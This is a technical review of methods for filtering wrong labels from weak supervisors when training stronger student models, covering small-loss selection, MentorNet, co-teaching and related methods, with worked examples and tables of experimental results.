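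The same difficulty affects the choice of warm-up length. One epoch is short for image training but may already be too long for a strong student, and weak validation labels are a poor guide to when to stop. The measure that Forouzesh and colleagues developed may not help either, because it tracks how readily a network fits random labels, and a student could learn systematic errors without fitting random labels any more readily.

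### How often students copy errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and supervisor made the same prediction on test inputs. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copied some of the supervisor's errors.

In a two-class task, agreement and accuracy are enough to calculate b for the crude rule that keeps a label if it matches the student's prediction. Let s be the student's accuracy and g its agreement with the supervisor. The student is right when it agrees with a correct label or disagrees with a wrong one, which gives:

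s = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)

g = pa + (1 − p)b

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives:

b = 0.5 + (g − s) ÷ (2(1 − p))

For example, if the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 78% of the time, and they agree 84% of the time, then b is 0.6 and label precision is 79%. Measuring the two accuracies requires true labels for a sample.

By the formula, b is above one half whenever the student agrees with its supervisor more often than it is right. Burns and colleagues mention students being right more often than they agreed with their supervisor only in a few settings, where they had added a loss term that rewards confident predictions. So after plain fine-tuning, most students probably shared more than half of their supervisor's errors. The share may have been lower earlier in training, when accuracy peaked.

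Larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. Cross-entropy loss showed the same trend, so this is the most direct evidence that a stronger student's loss is higher on wrong weak labels. However, the measurements were made on test inputs after training, and Burns and colleagues note that students may find errors hard to fit only because the fine-tuning data is limited.

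The results on chess puzzles show that disagreement with the supervisor is not always useful. Larger students again agreed less with a given supervisor, but they recovered a smaller share of the performance gap. A chess student that rejects a bad move can still choose another bad one, which cannot happen when there are only two classes. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In such cases, a warm-up on weak labels damages the knowledge that selection is supposed to use.

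### Equal accuracy, different errors

The supervisors in these comparisons differed in accuracy as well as in their kinds of error. To isolate the kind of error, Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor. One set contained the supervisor's own labels. For the others, they started from the true labels and flipped one of the following groups:

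- random examples
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
- the examples on which a strong model trained on true labels was least confident
- the examples on which that model was most confidently correct

The students' performance varied widely between these sets. When the labels contained the supervisor's own errors, students often improved at first and then began to learn the errors. Students learned the errors much faster when the longest examples had the wrong labels, since length is easy to detect. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training without learning the errors.

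In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivial to predict by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The weak labels and the student's prior knowledge were unchanged, but average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student could fit correct and wrong labels equally easily by copying the supervisor's answer, so the loss would presumably have been low on both.

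This could happen by accident if the student's input includes the supervisor's explanation or confidence score, or formatting that depends on the supervisor's answer. Removing these traces before training is an easy precaution.

In a simpler set of experiments, where errors were partly random and partly systematic, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a language model's internal activations for a set of science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the numbers in each activation, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce its supervisor exactly, and it was not much more accurate. When they replaced the supervisor's errors with an equal number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

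They then added random errors to one such supervisor's labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had overcome the random errors without any selection, but kept the systematic ones.

Adding more random noise to weak labels does not correct their systematic errors. When Burns and colleagues did this in their main experiments, the students copied the supervisor less closely, especially early in training, but performed no better at the end.

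### Labels from large language models

Labels from large language models probably combine both kinds of error, since some of the mistakes recur across models. Ye and colleagues compared these errors with simulated ones, which behaved differently. The asymmetric noise always moved a label to the next class in the list, and the instance-dependent noise changed considerably with the random seed. A selection method that works on one of these simulations may therefore do much worse on labels from a language model.

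Two studies examined how a student fits such labels as it trains. In both, the student was much smaller than the language model that labelled its data, so the studies cover only part of the weak-to-strong problem. They mostly used parsing, the task of dividing a sentence into nested phrases, and scored it with F1, which measures the overlap between two parses.

Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, used Codex, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to parse news and biomedical text. The student, T5-base (220 million parameters), matched the more accurate parses sooner than the less accurate ones. Zhao suggests this happened because Codex's errors were inconsistent, so learning one did not help the student fit the next.

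Zhao then used this difference to select data. After two epochs, he kept the half of the examples where the student's parses best matched Codex's, and trained a new student on them. Codex had access to either 50 or 250 human-labelled examples.

| Text | Human-labelled examples | F1, all labels | F1, best-matched half |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| News | 250 | 77.4 | 78.4 |
| Biomedical | 50 | 65.6 | 68.2 |
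| Biomedical | 250 | 66.7 | 68.4 |

Selection improved results in all four cases with half as much data. It also helped when the same model was both teacher and student, where shared mistakes should be most common. F1 on news text rose from 79.2 to 81.0.

These results support early selection, but sentence difficulty could explain part of the pattern. Codex probably made more mistakes on long or unusual sentences, which a student learns slowly even from correct labels. Zhao found that both models parsed some of the worst-matched sentences badly, and a student trained without such sentences may parse them poorly.

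In *Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained T5-base on 4,000 parses from GPT-3.5 Turbo until it fitted them almost perfectly, with an average F1 of 97 against these training labels. By then, the training loss was no longer much help in identifying which parses were wrong.

They then chose 100 sentences that GPT-3.5 had parsed accurately (average F1 of 96.3 against the truth) and 100 that it had parsed poorly (31.8). The student had fitted all 200 labels perfectly. They trained a new student on the rest of the training set and compared its predictions for these 200 sentences with the GPT-3.5 labels. The new student matched the accurate labels closely but not the poor ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the original student had learned a general pattern from the accurate labels and memorized the poor ones individually.

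Difficulty is again a possible explanation, because two parsers are more likely to disagree on a hard sentence. Even so, the experiment suggests a way to score labels after the early period. A new student that never trained on an example can have a high loss on its wrong label, even when a student that did train on it has a loss near zero. This works only if the errors don't follow a pattern. If they do, as in the experiment with long prompts, the new student will learn the pattern from the remaining examples.

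### Random errors in fine-tuned language models

Random errors can still do serious damage during fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels at random in a two-class sentiment task and tested three models on clean data.

| Model | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
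| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Even with 40% of the labels flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones three to two, so a model that had learned only the label frequencies would still predict the right class. The drops in accuracy therefore suggest that the models went on to fit individual wrong labels, or that they never learned the frequencies properly. These are final accuracies, so they do not show whether stopping earlier would have been better. The results are also somewhat erratic, as Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none.

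*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* also reviews earlier studies of BERT, an older pretrained language model. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) fine-tuned BERT on noisy labels for names in text and identified three phases, called fitting, settling and memorization. The internal representations of wrongly labelled examples drifted during the memorization phase. This suggests that pretrained models can also have a period between learning the task and memorizing wrong labels. However, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT withstood artificial label noise but became much less accurate with realistic, instance-dependent errors. The length of the settling phase under random noise may therefore poorly predict how long a warm-up on weak labels can last.

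Training fewer weights might slow memorization. According to the same review, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, were generally more robust than full fine-tuning. But with 40% of the labels flipped, LoRA made little difference to GPT-2, which reached 73.9% accuracy with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found no benefit from LoRA, dropout or stronger weight decay in their weak-to-strong experiments.

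### How much data an early peak requires

The number of weak labels also affects whether there is a useful early period. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed this in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using a small artificial problem with two classes. Each input contains random noise and features that indicate its class, some easy and some hard. The weak supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy features, while the strong student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

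In the main experiment, 40% of inputs had only easy features, 30% only hard features, and 30% both. The supervisor had to guess on inputs with only hard features, so it got about half of them wrong, or 15% of all inputs. On inputs with both kinds, it used the easy feature and was nearly always right. The student can learn what the hard feature means from these inputs. Overall, about 75% of the inputs with a hard feature were labeled correctly.

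Oh and colleagues proved that, with enough data, training passes through a point at which the student predicts the true class of every training example, and so agrees with all of the correct weak labels and none of the wrong ones. With two classes, every correct label then has a loss below 0.69 and every wrong label has a loss above it, so selection by loss would be perfect.

With too little data, the student fits the noise in individual inputs faster than it learns the features, and the theory gives no such point. Experiments with three training sets illustrate the difference:

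- **75 examples:** The student fitted all its training labels, but its test accuracy stayed close to its supervisor's.
- **2,000 examples:** Training accuracy again rose first, but test accuracy eventually passed the supervisor's.
- **20,000 examples:** Test accuracy rose faster than training accuracy and became nearly perfect. It then fell as the student fitted the wrong labels.

The student trained on 2,000 examples outperformed its supervisor even though it had no clear early period of fitting only the correct labels. A good final PGR is therefore not evidence that early loss could have separated the correct labels from the incorrect ones.

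The result with 20,000 examples suggests comparing the student's accuracy on a small set of true labels with the share of weak labels it fits. If accuracy rises well above that share, the student is learning the task and leaving some weak labels unfitted. If the student fits the weak labels first, a low loss may only mean that it has memorized them.

Oh and colleagues saw a similar effect of sample size with modified images of handwritten digits. After 300 epochs, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 examples, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, and these figures do not cover early training.

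The artificial problem is also unusually favourable to selection. Where the supervisor lacks an easy feature, its answer depends on noise, so its errors are effectively random. A real supervisor may be consistently wrong on hard inputs. More data would then give the student more chances to learn those errors as well as the task.

### When the early loss can separate the labels

The early loss is useful for finding wrong labels if the student learns the true classes before it learns to reproduce its supervisor's errors. This is most likely when the student is much stronger than its supervisor, has enough examples to learn the task quickly, and sees wrong labels scattered among similar inputs with correct labels. Even then, the useful period may end within the first epoch.

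Once the student has learned an easy cue, such as length, its loss cannot identify errors that follow that cue. The loss also fails to identify errors if the input reveals the supervisor's answer. If the student already shares a misconception with its supervisor, the loss may not expose the resulting errors at any point in training.

Most supervisors probably make some errors that the student can imitate and some that it cannot. Suppose the weak labels are 70% accurate, and selection keeps 90% of correct labels, 90% of imitable errors and 10% of other errors. The result then depends on how many of the errors are imitable:

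| Imitable share of all errors | Label precision after selection | Imitable share of the errors kept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 81% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% | 96% |

Selection improves precision in every row, but most of the remaining errors are ones a student can imitate. In the mixed experiment by Burns and colleagues, the student overcame random errors without selection but copied the systematic ones, so selection by loss would mainly have removed the less harmful errors. Selection by loss could help more where random errors also cause serious damage, as they did for Qwen2 in the sentiment task.

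## Ranking examples with one network and deciding how many to keep

With a single network, the result of small-loss selection depends on how long the warm-up lasts, which loss is used for ranking, whether each class is ranked separately, and how many examples are kept.

### How long to warm up

*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) notes that selection suffers when the warm-up is too short or too long. Image researchers often set the warm-up to a fixed share of a long training run. But a strong student's accuracy can peak within its first epoch, so it makes more sense to count its warm-up in updates and compare several checkpoints.

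A small sample with true labels is enough for that comparison. The usual score is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing scores 0.5. *LiLAW* (2025) reports AUROC for several ranking methods on CIFAR-100 with half the labels flipped symmetrically. Between the third and tenth epochs, the AUROC of Data-IQ fell from 0.94 to 0.83, while that of the area under the margin fell only from 0.97 to 0.96. The area under the margin averages, over training, how far the network's score for the given label exceeds its highest score for any other label. The timing of the selection therefore matters more for some rankings than for others.

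### Which loss to rank by

The loss on one example can vary a lot between epochs. Suppose a correct label has losses of 0.4, 1.5 and 0.5 in three successive epochs, and a wrong label has losses of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. Ranking by the second epoch's loss would put the wrong label first, but ranking by average loss (0.80 for the correct label and 1.13 for the wrong one) puts the correct label first.

Gui and colleagues therefore rank examples by mean loss. They train on all the examples, record each example's loss after every epoch, then select a set and train the final classifier on it. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, 94.6% of the labels selected by mean loss were correct, compared with 92.3% for co-teaching, which uses the current loss. The two methods differ in other ways too, so averaging may not explain the whole gain.

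The average loss should include only checkpoints from before the student learns its supervisor's errors. If a strong student learns them after half an epoch, losses from later checkpoints will make the wrong labels look more like correct ones.

### Whether to rank within each class

The theorem behind small-loss selection only compares examples with the same observed label. Losses on different labels may not be comparable, because one class can be harder for a network than another. The eight reviews below show the effect. Six of the labels are correct, so we keep six examples, either the six with the lowest losses overall or the three with the lowest losses for each label.

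| Review | Weak label | Label is | Mean loss | Kept by overall ranking | Kept by ranking within labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Correct | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Positive | Correct | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Positive | Correct | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Positive | Wrong | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Negative | Correct | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Negative | Correct | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
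| 7 | Negative | Correct | 0.90 | No | Yes |
| 8 | Negative | Wrong | 1.60 | No | No |

The overall ranking keeps review 4, whose label is wrong, and drops review 7, whose label is correct. Ranking within each label drops review 4 and keeps review 7, because a loss of 0.60 is high for a "positive" label and 0.90 is not especially high for a "negative" one.

Ranking within labels can also make the selection worse. Suppose the losses stay the same, but review 4 is correctly labelled and review 7 is not. The overall ranking keeps all six correct labels, while keeping three reviews with each label drops review 4 and keeps review 7. The right numbers would be four "positive" labels and two "negative" ones, so ranking within labels requires an estimate of the error rate for each label.

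When Gui and colleagues flipped labels between similar classes, such as trucks to cars, and left other classes clean, ranking within classes raised label precision from 92.0% to 95.0% at the highest noise level. It made almost no difference with symmetric noise, which affects every class equally.

According to *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation* (2020), models tend to have low losses on the majority class early in training, so ranking all examples together favours that class. Ranking within each class would avoid this, but a mini-batch may contain only one or two examples of a rare class, too few to rank. The losses then have to come from a separate pass over the whole dataset.

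### How many to keep

The natural starting point is the share of labels that are correct. Gui and colleagues keep slightly less than that, since the examples near the cut-off are the most doubtful. If a share η of the examples with a given label are wrong, they keep the larger of two shares:

1 − (1 + β)η  or  (1 − β)(1 − η)

They set β to 0.2. With 20% of the labels wrong, the rule keeps 76% of the examples instead of 80%. With 60% wrong, it keeps 32% instead of 40%.

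Applying this rule to each label can distort the balance between classes. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, and its only mistakes are labeling 400 of the positive ones "negative". All 600 "positive" labels are correct, so the rule keeps them all. Of the 1,400 "negative" labels, 400 are wrong, and the rule keeps 920. The selected set is then 61% "negative", although the true classes are equal. Keeping 600 of each would restore the balance but discard many correct labels. Gui and colleagues suggest going halfway between these two selections, which here means keeping 600 "positive" and 760 "negative" labels.

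They assumed the error rates were known. In weak-to-strong training, estimating these rates and the true class shares requires a sample with true labels. Another option is to fit a mixture model to the losses and use it to estimate how likely each example is to belong to the low-loss group.

### MentorNet: from a threshold to learned weights

Instead of fixing the number of examples, a method can keep every example whose loss is below a threshold, or give each one a weight. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, cover both options with a single objective for the network they are training, which they call the StudentNet:

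(1/n) × sum of vᵢℓᵢ + G(v; λ) + θ‖w‖²

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, vᵢ is that example's weight (between 0 and 1), and w stands for the student's parameters. The last term is weight decay. The function G determines how the weights depend on the losses. Without G, setting every weight to zero would minimise the first term, and the student would learn nothing.

In self-paced learning, an earlier method, G subtracts λ for each unit of weight, so example i contributes vᵢ(ℓᵢ − λ), apart from a constant factor. A weight of 1 minimizes this if the loss is below λ, and a weight of 0 does if it is above. For the student, this is equivalent to capping every loss at λ. An example above the cap contributes no gradient, which removes the large gradient that a wrong label would otherwise produce once the student predicts the true class.

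Self-paced learning normally raises its loss threshold λ during training to admit harder examples. This is risky when some labels are wrong, because it admits mislabeled examples just as the network becomes more likely to memorize them. Co-teaching instead starts with almost all the examples and gradually keeps fewer.

Jiang and colleagues also use a smoother rule with two settings, λ₁ and λ₂:

weight = 1 − (ℓ − λ₁) ÷ λ₂, limited to the range from 0 to 1

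With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, an example with a loss of 0.3 gets a weight of 1, a loss of 1.2 gets 0.3, and a loss of 1.5 or more gets 0. A small error in the loss changes the weight slightly instead of including or excluding the example entirely.

Both rules are fixed in advance. The more ambitious version trains a second network, the MentorNet, to choose the weights:

1. **Burn-in.** For the first 20% of training, drop examples at random, regardless of their loss.
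2. **Train the MentorNet.** Take 5,000 examples whose true labels are known. For each one, give the MentorNet the student's current loss, the difference between that loss and a running average of a chosen percentile of recent losses, the given label, and how far training has progressed. Train it to output 1 if the given label is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Train the student.** In each mini-batch, use the MentorNet's outputs as weights on the student's losses.
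4. **Update the MentorNet.** Retrain it three quarters of the way through, because the student's losses now mean something different.

After training, the student makes predictions without the MentorNet. The table gives validation accuracy for a ResNet-101 student trained with 40% or 80% of the labels replaced by random classes.

| Weights | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
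|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 69% | 18% | 45% | 8% |
| Self-paced threshold | 85% | 28% | 55% | 13% |
| Linear rule | 77% | 33% | 56% | 14% |
| Learned by the MentorNet | 89% | 49% | 68% | 35% |

On CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the simple threshold gained 16 points and MentorNet's learned weights gained 20. MentorNet had a larger advantage in the other three columns. Its weights generally fell as the loss rose, so it had learned a version of small-loss selection. It also gave more weight to high-loss examples early in training than later.

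The gains were much smaller with a small Inception network as the student. At 40% noise, learned weights raised accuracy by only three points on each dataset. At 80% noise on CIFAR-10, the self-paced threshold lowered accuracy from 42% to 33%. The small network could not fully fit even clean training data, so there was probably less memorization to prevent.

Jiang and colleagues compare models at the end of training, which understates how well ordinary training can do. Gui and colleagues report both the final accuracy and the accuracy at the checkpoint with the best validation score. On CIFAR-10 with a symmetric noise setting of 50%, ordinary training ended at 55.2% but reached 84.9% at that checkpoint. Their selection method reached 88.2%, which is 33 points above ordinary training's final accuracy but only about 3 points above its accuracy at the best checkpoint. Tests of selection therefore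 need an early-stopped model as a baseline.

The MentorNet used for CIFAR-100 learned how to weight examples on CIFAR-10, so it needed no true labels for CIFAR-100. A user might learn a weighting on a task with known answers and apply it to a task without them. However, both datasets had the same rate of random errors. A weak supervisor's errors may differ much more between tasks.

### Giving rarely selected examples a chance

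If selection keeps rejecting an unusual example with a correct label, its high loss may never fall.

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels*, address this by giving a bonus to examples that the method has rarely selected. They average the losses over a recent window, after shrinking extreme values. One version replaces each loss ℓ with ln(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2), which barely changes a loss of 0.5 but reduces a loss of 5 to 2.9. They then subtract a bonus of roughly

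σ²t ÷ (n − σ²)

where t is the number of losses in the window, n is how often the method selected the example in that window, and σ² sets the size of the bonus. With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, an example selected all five times gets a bonus of 0.10, and one selected once gets 0.56. An average loss of 0.9 on the second example then becomes 0.34, which ranks ahead of an average loss of 0.6 on the first, which becomes 0.50. If a trial update reduces the loss, the example can stay in the set. If not, it drops out again.

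The formula as written fails for an example that the method never selected in the window. With n = 0, the denominator is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty of about 5. An implementation needs a minimum value for n, such as 1.

The bonus mattered most when some classes were rare. Xia and colleagues removed 99% of the training images for five of the ten MNIST digits, so that those digits made up about 1% of the data, and then added label errors. At the lowest error rate, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those selected with the bonus. Test accuracy with the bonus was nearly 30 points higher than with the other methods. On ordinary CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent errors, the bonus added only 0.4 points to co-teaching's 73.3%. All these experiments used two networks and a known error rate, although the same ranking would work with one network.

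The bonus also makes examples with wrong labels more likely to be selected. A trial update reduces the loss on an error the model can imitate as readily as on a correct label, so this method cannot distinguish them.

### Ranking by when the network learns a label

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, try to separate hard correct examples from wrong labels by training for longer. They record the first epoch at which the network has predicted an example's given label for k epochs in a row. If k is 3 and the network predicts the label in epochs 2, 4, 5 and 6, the example counts as learned at epoch 6. The match in epoch 2 does not count because it may have been a fluctuation.

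Training stops once the network has learned, in this sense, a set share of the examples, and the method removes the rest. It then trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples, and repeats this cycle until it has removed about as many examples as there are wrong labels. Each round removes only the most suspicious examples, which gives the network more time to learn hard examples with correct labels before the method discards them.

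The next table compares this ranking with ranking by loss on 45,000 images, about 40% of which had instance-dependent label errors.

| Dataset | Ranking | Correct labels among the first 25,000 | Wrong labels among the last 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 71.4% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Epoch learned | 81.5% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Loss | 65.3% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Epoch learned | 84.4% | 91.8% |

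On CIFAR-100, the examples with the highest losses were hardly more likely to be mislabelled than a random sample. Both rankings came from the same deliberately long training runs, so the comparison may understate how well ranking by loss would have worked earlier in training.

Some wrong labels survived every round. Yuan, Feng and Liu found that these images often resembled typical members of the wrong class. When they restored the true labels, the images moved down the ranking, from an average position of 22,341 to 28,452. These imitable errors were easier for the network to learn than the correct labels.

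Late Stopping took 9.5 hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.3 for co-teaching. It is also hard to apply to a strong student that trains for only one or two epochs, because it relies on counting over many epochs. Frequent checkpoints could replace epochs in the count, but the student might still learn a systematic error before it learns the hard correct examples.

### A sieve that sets its own threshold

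The methods so far need an error rate or a hand-tuned setting to decide how many examples to keep. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a sample sieve that calculates a separate threshold for each example. It keeps an example if the loss on its given label is lower than the average loss over all possible labels.

With two classes, as in most weak-to-strong experiments, the sieve's threshold keeps a label whenever the student gives it a probability above 0.5. This is the same as the existing rule of keeping every label that matches the student's prediction.

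With more classes, the rule can be too lenient. Suppose a network gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.9, the given label 0.05, and the other eight 0.00625 each. The loss on the given label is 3.0, but the average loss over all ten classes is 4.4, so the sieve keeps the label despite its low probability. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions, because only the predicted label passes the sieve as the probabilities approach 0 or 1.

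They prove that the sieve never removes a correct label if the network gives that label a higher probability than uniform guessing would. They also prove that it can separate correct and wrong labels perfectly, even with instance-dependent errors, under these conditions:

- Each input has one clearly correct class.
- For every input, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.
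- The strength of the confidence term is within a certain range, which may not exist if the errors are extreme.
- The network is flexible enough and has enough data.

Because a weak supervisor labels inputs deterministically, its errors violate the second condition, and the guarantee of perfect separation doesn't cover weak labels.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent errors, the sieve reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for ordinary training and 69.5% for co-teaching. With 60% errors, the figures were 79.7%, 44.6% and 34.6%. Small-loss selection was thus worse than no selection at both error rates. However, Yuan, Feng and Liu found co-teaching one point better than ordinary training at 40%. Much of the sieve's advantage may come from its training loss, since a related loss that encourages confidence but uses every label reached 81.1% with 40% errors.

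### Why one network compounds its mistakes

When a network trains on examples it selects, each selection changes the losses that determine the next one. Han and colleagues compare this to self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, and argue that errors accumulate in the same way.

Suppose ten similar sarcastic reviews are all negative, but the supervisor labels six "negative" and four "positive". At the end of the warm-up, the student gives each review a 0.55 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.60 on the four wrong labels and 0.80 on the six correct ones, so a cut-off of 0.7 keeps only the wrong labels. After more training on those four, the student's probability for "positive" rises to 0.9. The losses are now 0.11 on the wrong labels and 2.30 on the correct ones, so the next selection keeps the same wrong labels by a wider margin. If the student had kept training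 on all ten reviews, the six correct labels could have outweighed the four wrong ones.

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) calls this a "vicious cycle" and reports a poor result for small-loss selection in fine-tuned language models. On a question-classification dataset with 40% of the labels flipped symmetrically, 60.2% of the selected labels were correct, about the same as in a random sample. A feedback loop could explain this, but the method also kept about 88% of the examples, judging from its precision and recall. At that rate, even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of only 68%.

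They avoid the loop by using one model to identify the wrong labels and another to learn from the resulting data. Their detector had 99.3% precision on the same data, but it also trained on labels from GPT-4o, which the small-loss baseline did not have.

Gui and colleagues' procedure also avoids the loop, because the network that produces the losses trains on every example throughout. Late Stopping weakens the loop by starting a new network each round, though an example removed in one round never returns. Neither approach helps with an error that every new network learns just as easily.

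Little change in the selected set between rounds is not evidence that the selection is right. In the example with ten reviews, the selection becomes more stable as the student gets worse.

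## Selecting examples with two networks

When one network selects its own training examples, its mistakes affect what it selects next. Several methods therefore train two networks and let each influence which examples the other learns from. This helps only while the two networks make different mistakes.

### Decoupling: updating only where two networks disagree

As a classifier improves, it gets most of the correctly labelled examples right, so more and more of its remaining updates come from wrong labels. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, tried to prevent this with a pair of networks:

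1. Both networks predict the class of every example in a mini-batch.
2. The method keeps only the examples on which the two predictions differ.
3. Both networks update on those examples, using the given labels.

The networks update only when they disagree, and the label determines the direction of the update. As the networks improve, they disagree less often, so updates become rare even if many labels are wrong.

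Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the method on photographs of faces. They took gender labels from a service that guesses gender from a person's name, which mislabels some people whose names both men and women use. After 5,000 steps of ordinary training, they switched to updating on disagreements for the remaining 25,000. On the noisier of two versions of the dataset, final accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 92.2%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. At the best checkpoint the figures were 93.6% and 92.2%, so more than half of the final advantage came from a smaller decline late in training.

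The method cannot correct a mistake that both networks make, because they agree on it and so never update on it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove this for a simple problem in which each input has its own weight. Two randomly initialised predictors are each wrong on about half the inputs, so both are wrong on about a quarter, and they stay wrong there even if every label is correct. If the two predictors start identical, they never update at all. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz therefore recommend some ordinary training first, possibly on a different subset of the data for each network.

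Disagreement also does little to remove wrong labels. In experiments by Han and colleagues, the examples that Decoupling selected were correctly labeled about as often as examples in the whole dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair flipping, Decoupling reached 48.8% accuracy, slightly below the 49.5% from ordinary training.

### Co-teaching, step by step

Co-teaching combines two networks with small-loss selection. The networks, f and g, have the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each mini-batch:

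1. Both networks compute their loss on every example.
2. f selects the share R(T) of the examples that have the lowest loss under f.
3. g selects the same share, using its own losses.
4. f updates on the examples that g selected.
5. g updates on the examples that f selected.

The keep rate falls during the first epochs and then stays constant:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/T_k, 1)

Here τ is the estimated share of wrong labels, and T_k is the epoch at which the keep rate stops falling. With a batch of 128, τ = 0.45 and T_k = 10, each network selects about 122 examples at epoch 1, 99 at epoch 5, and 70 from epoch 10 on. This gradual fall replaces a separate warm-up. Han and colleagues' pseudocode updates the keep rate at the end of each epoch, so an exact implementation applies each value one epoch later.

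This schedule would be too slow for most strong students. Ten epochs of CIFAR-10 at this batch size take about 3,900 updates. A student that trains for two epochs with the same settings would still keep 91% of its examples at the end, although 45% of the labels are wrong. For such a student, T_k should be counted in updates, like the warm-up.

The previous section gave an example of ten negative, sarcastic reviews, four of which were wrongly labeled positive. A single network gave each review a 0.55 probability of being positive, so it selected only the four wrong labels, and training on them made the network worse.

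Suppose that f gives each review a probability of 0.55 and g gives it 0.45. Then f selects the four wrong labels and g selects the six correct ones. After the exchange, f trains on the six correct labels and g on the four wrong ones. Each label pushes with a force of 0.55, the gap between label and prediction, so f receives a total push of 3.3 towards "negative" and g receives 2.2 towards "positive". The exchange helps f and harms g, but the push in the right direction is larger.

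If both networks start at 0.55, they both select the four wrong labels, and swapping the selections changes nothing. The exchange only passes each network's mistakes to a peer that may not learn them, without making either selection cleaner. Han and colleagues compare this to students who overlook errors in their own exam papers but notice them in a classmate's.

### Results on image data

The 2018 experiments trained a nine-layer image network from scratch for 200 epochs. The figures are test accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. MentorNet here refers to its simplest version, in which a single network selects its own low-loss examples, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of adding a second network.

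| Label noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair flipping, 45% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |

The second network added 14.5 points under pair flipping but only 2.9 and 1.6 points under symmetric noise. Pair flipping leaves a narrow gap between the losses on correct and wrong labels, so a single network makes more selection mistakes that a second network can correct. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where co-teaching scored 34.8% under 45% pair flipping, compared with 31.6% for MentorNet and 32.0% for ordinary training.

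Selection was not always the most accurate approach. On CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, a method that uses an estimated transition matrix to correct the predictions reached 84.6% accuracy, about two points above co-teaching. With 45% pair flipping, its accuracy fell to 6.6%.

### What a wrong noise estimate costs

Han and colleagues gave co-teaching the true error rate in these experiments. They also tested other values of τ on MNIST:

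| τ compared with the true error rate | Pair flipping, 45% | Symmetric, 50% | Symmetric, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 66.7% | 75.9% | 94.9% |
| 0.75 times | 77.9% | 82.0% | 96.3% |
| Equal | 87.6% | 91.3% | 97.3% |
| 1.25 times | 97.9% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 1.5 times | 69.5% | 79.4% | 99.4% |

Setting τ too low forces wrong labels into the selection. If τ is half the true pair-flipping rate of 45%, each network keeps 77.5% of its examples. Only 55% of all labels are correct, so even a perfect ranking would leave 29% of the selected labels wrong.

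Moderately overestimating the noise rate helped in all three settings, because it removes the doubtful examples near the cut-off. At 1.5 times the true rate, accuracy fell sharply in the two noisier settings, where the networks kept only 32.5% and 25% of the examples. Han and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training data.

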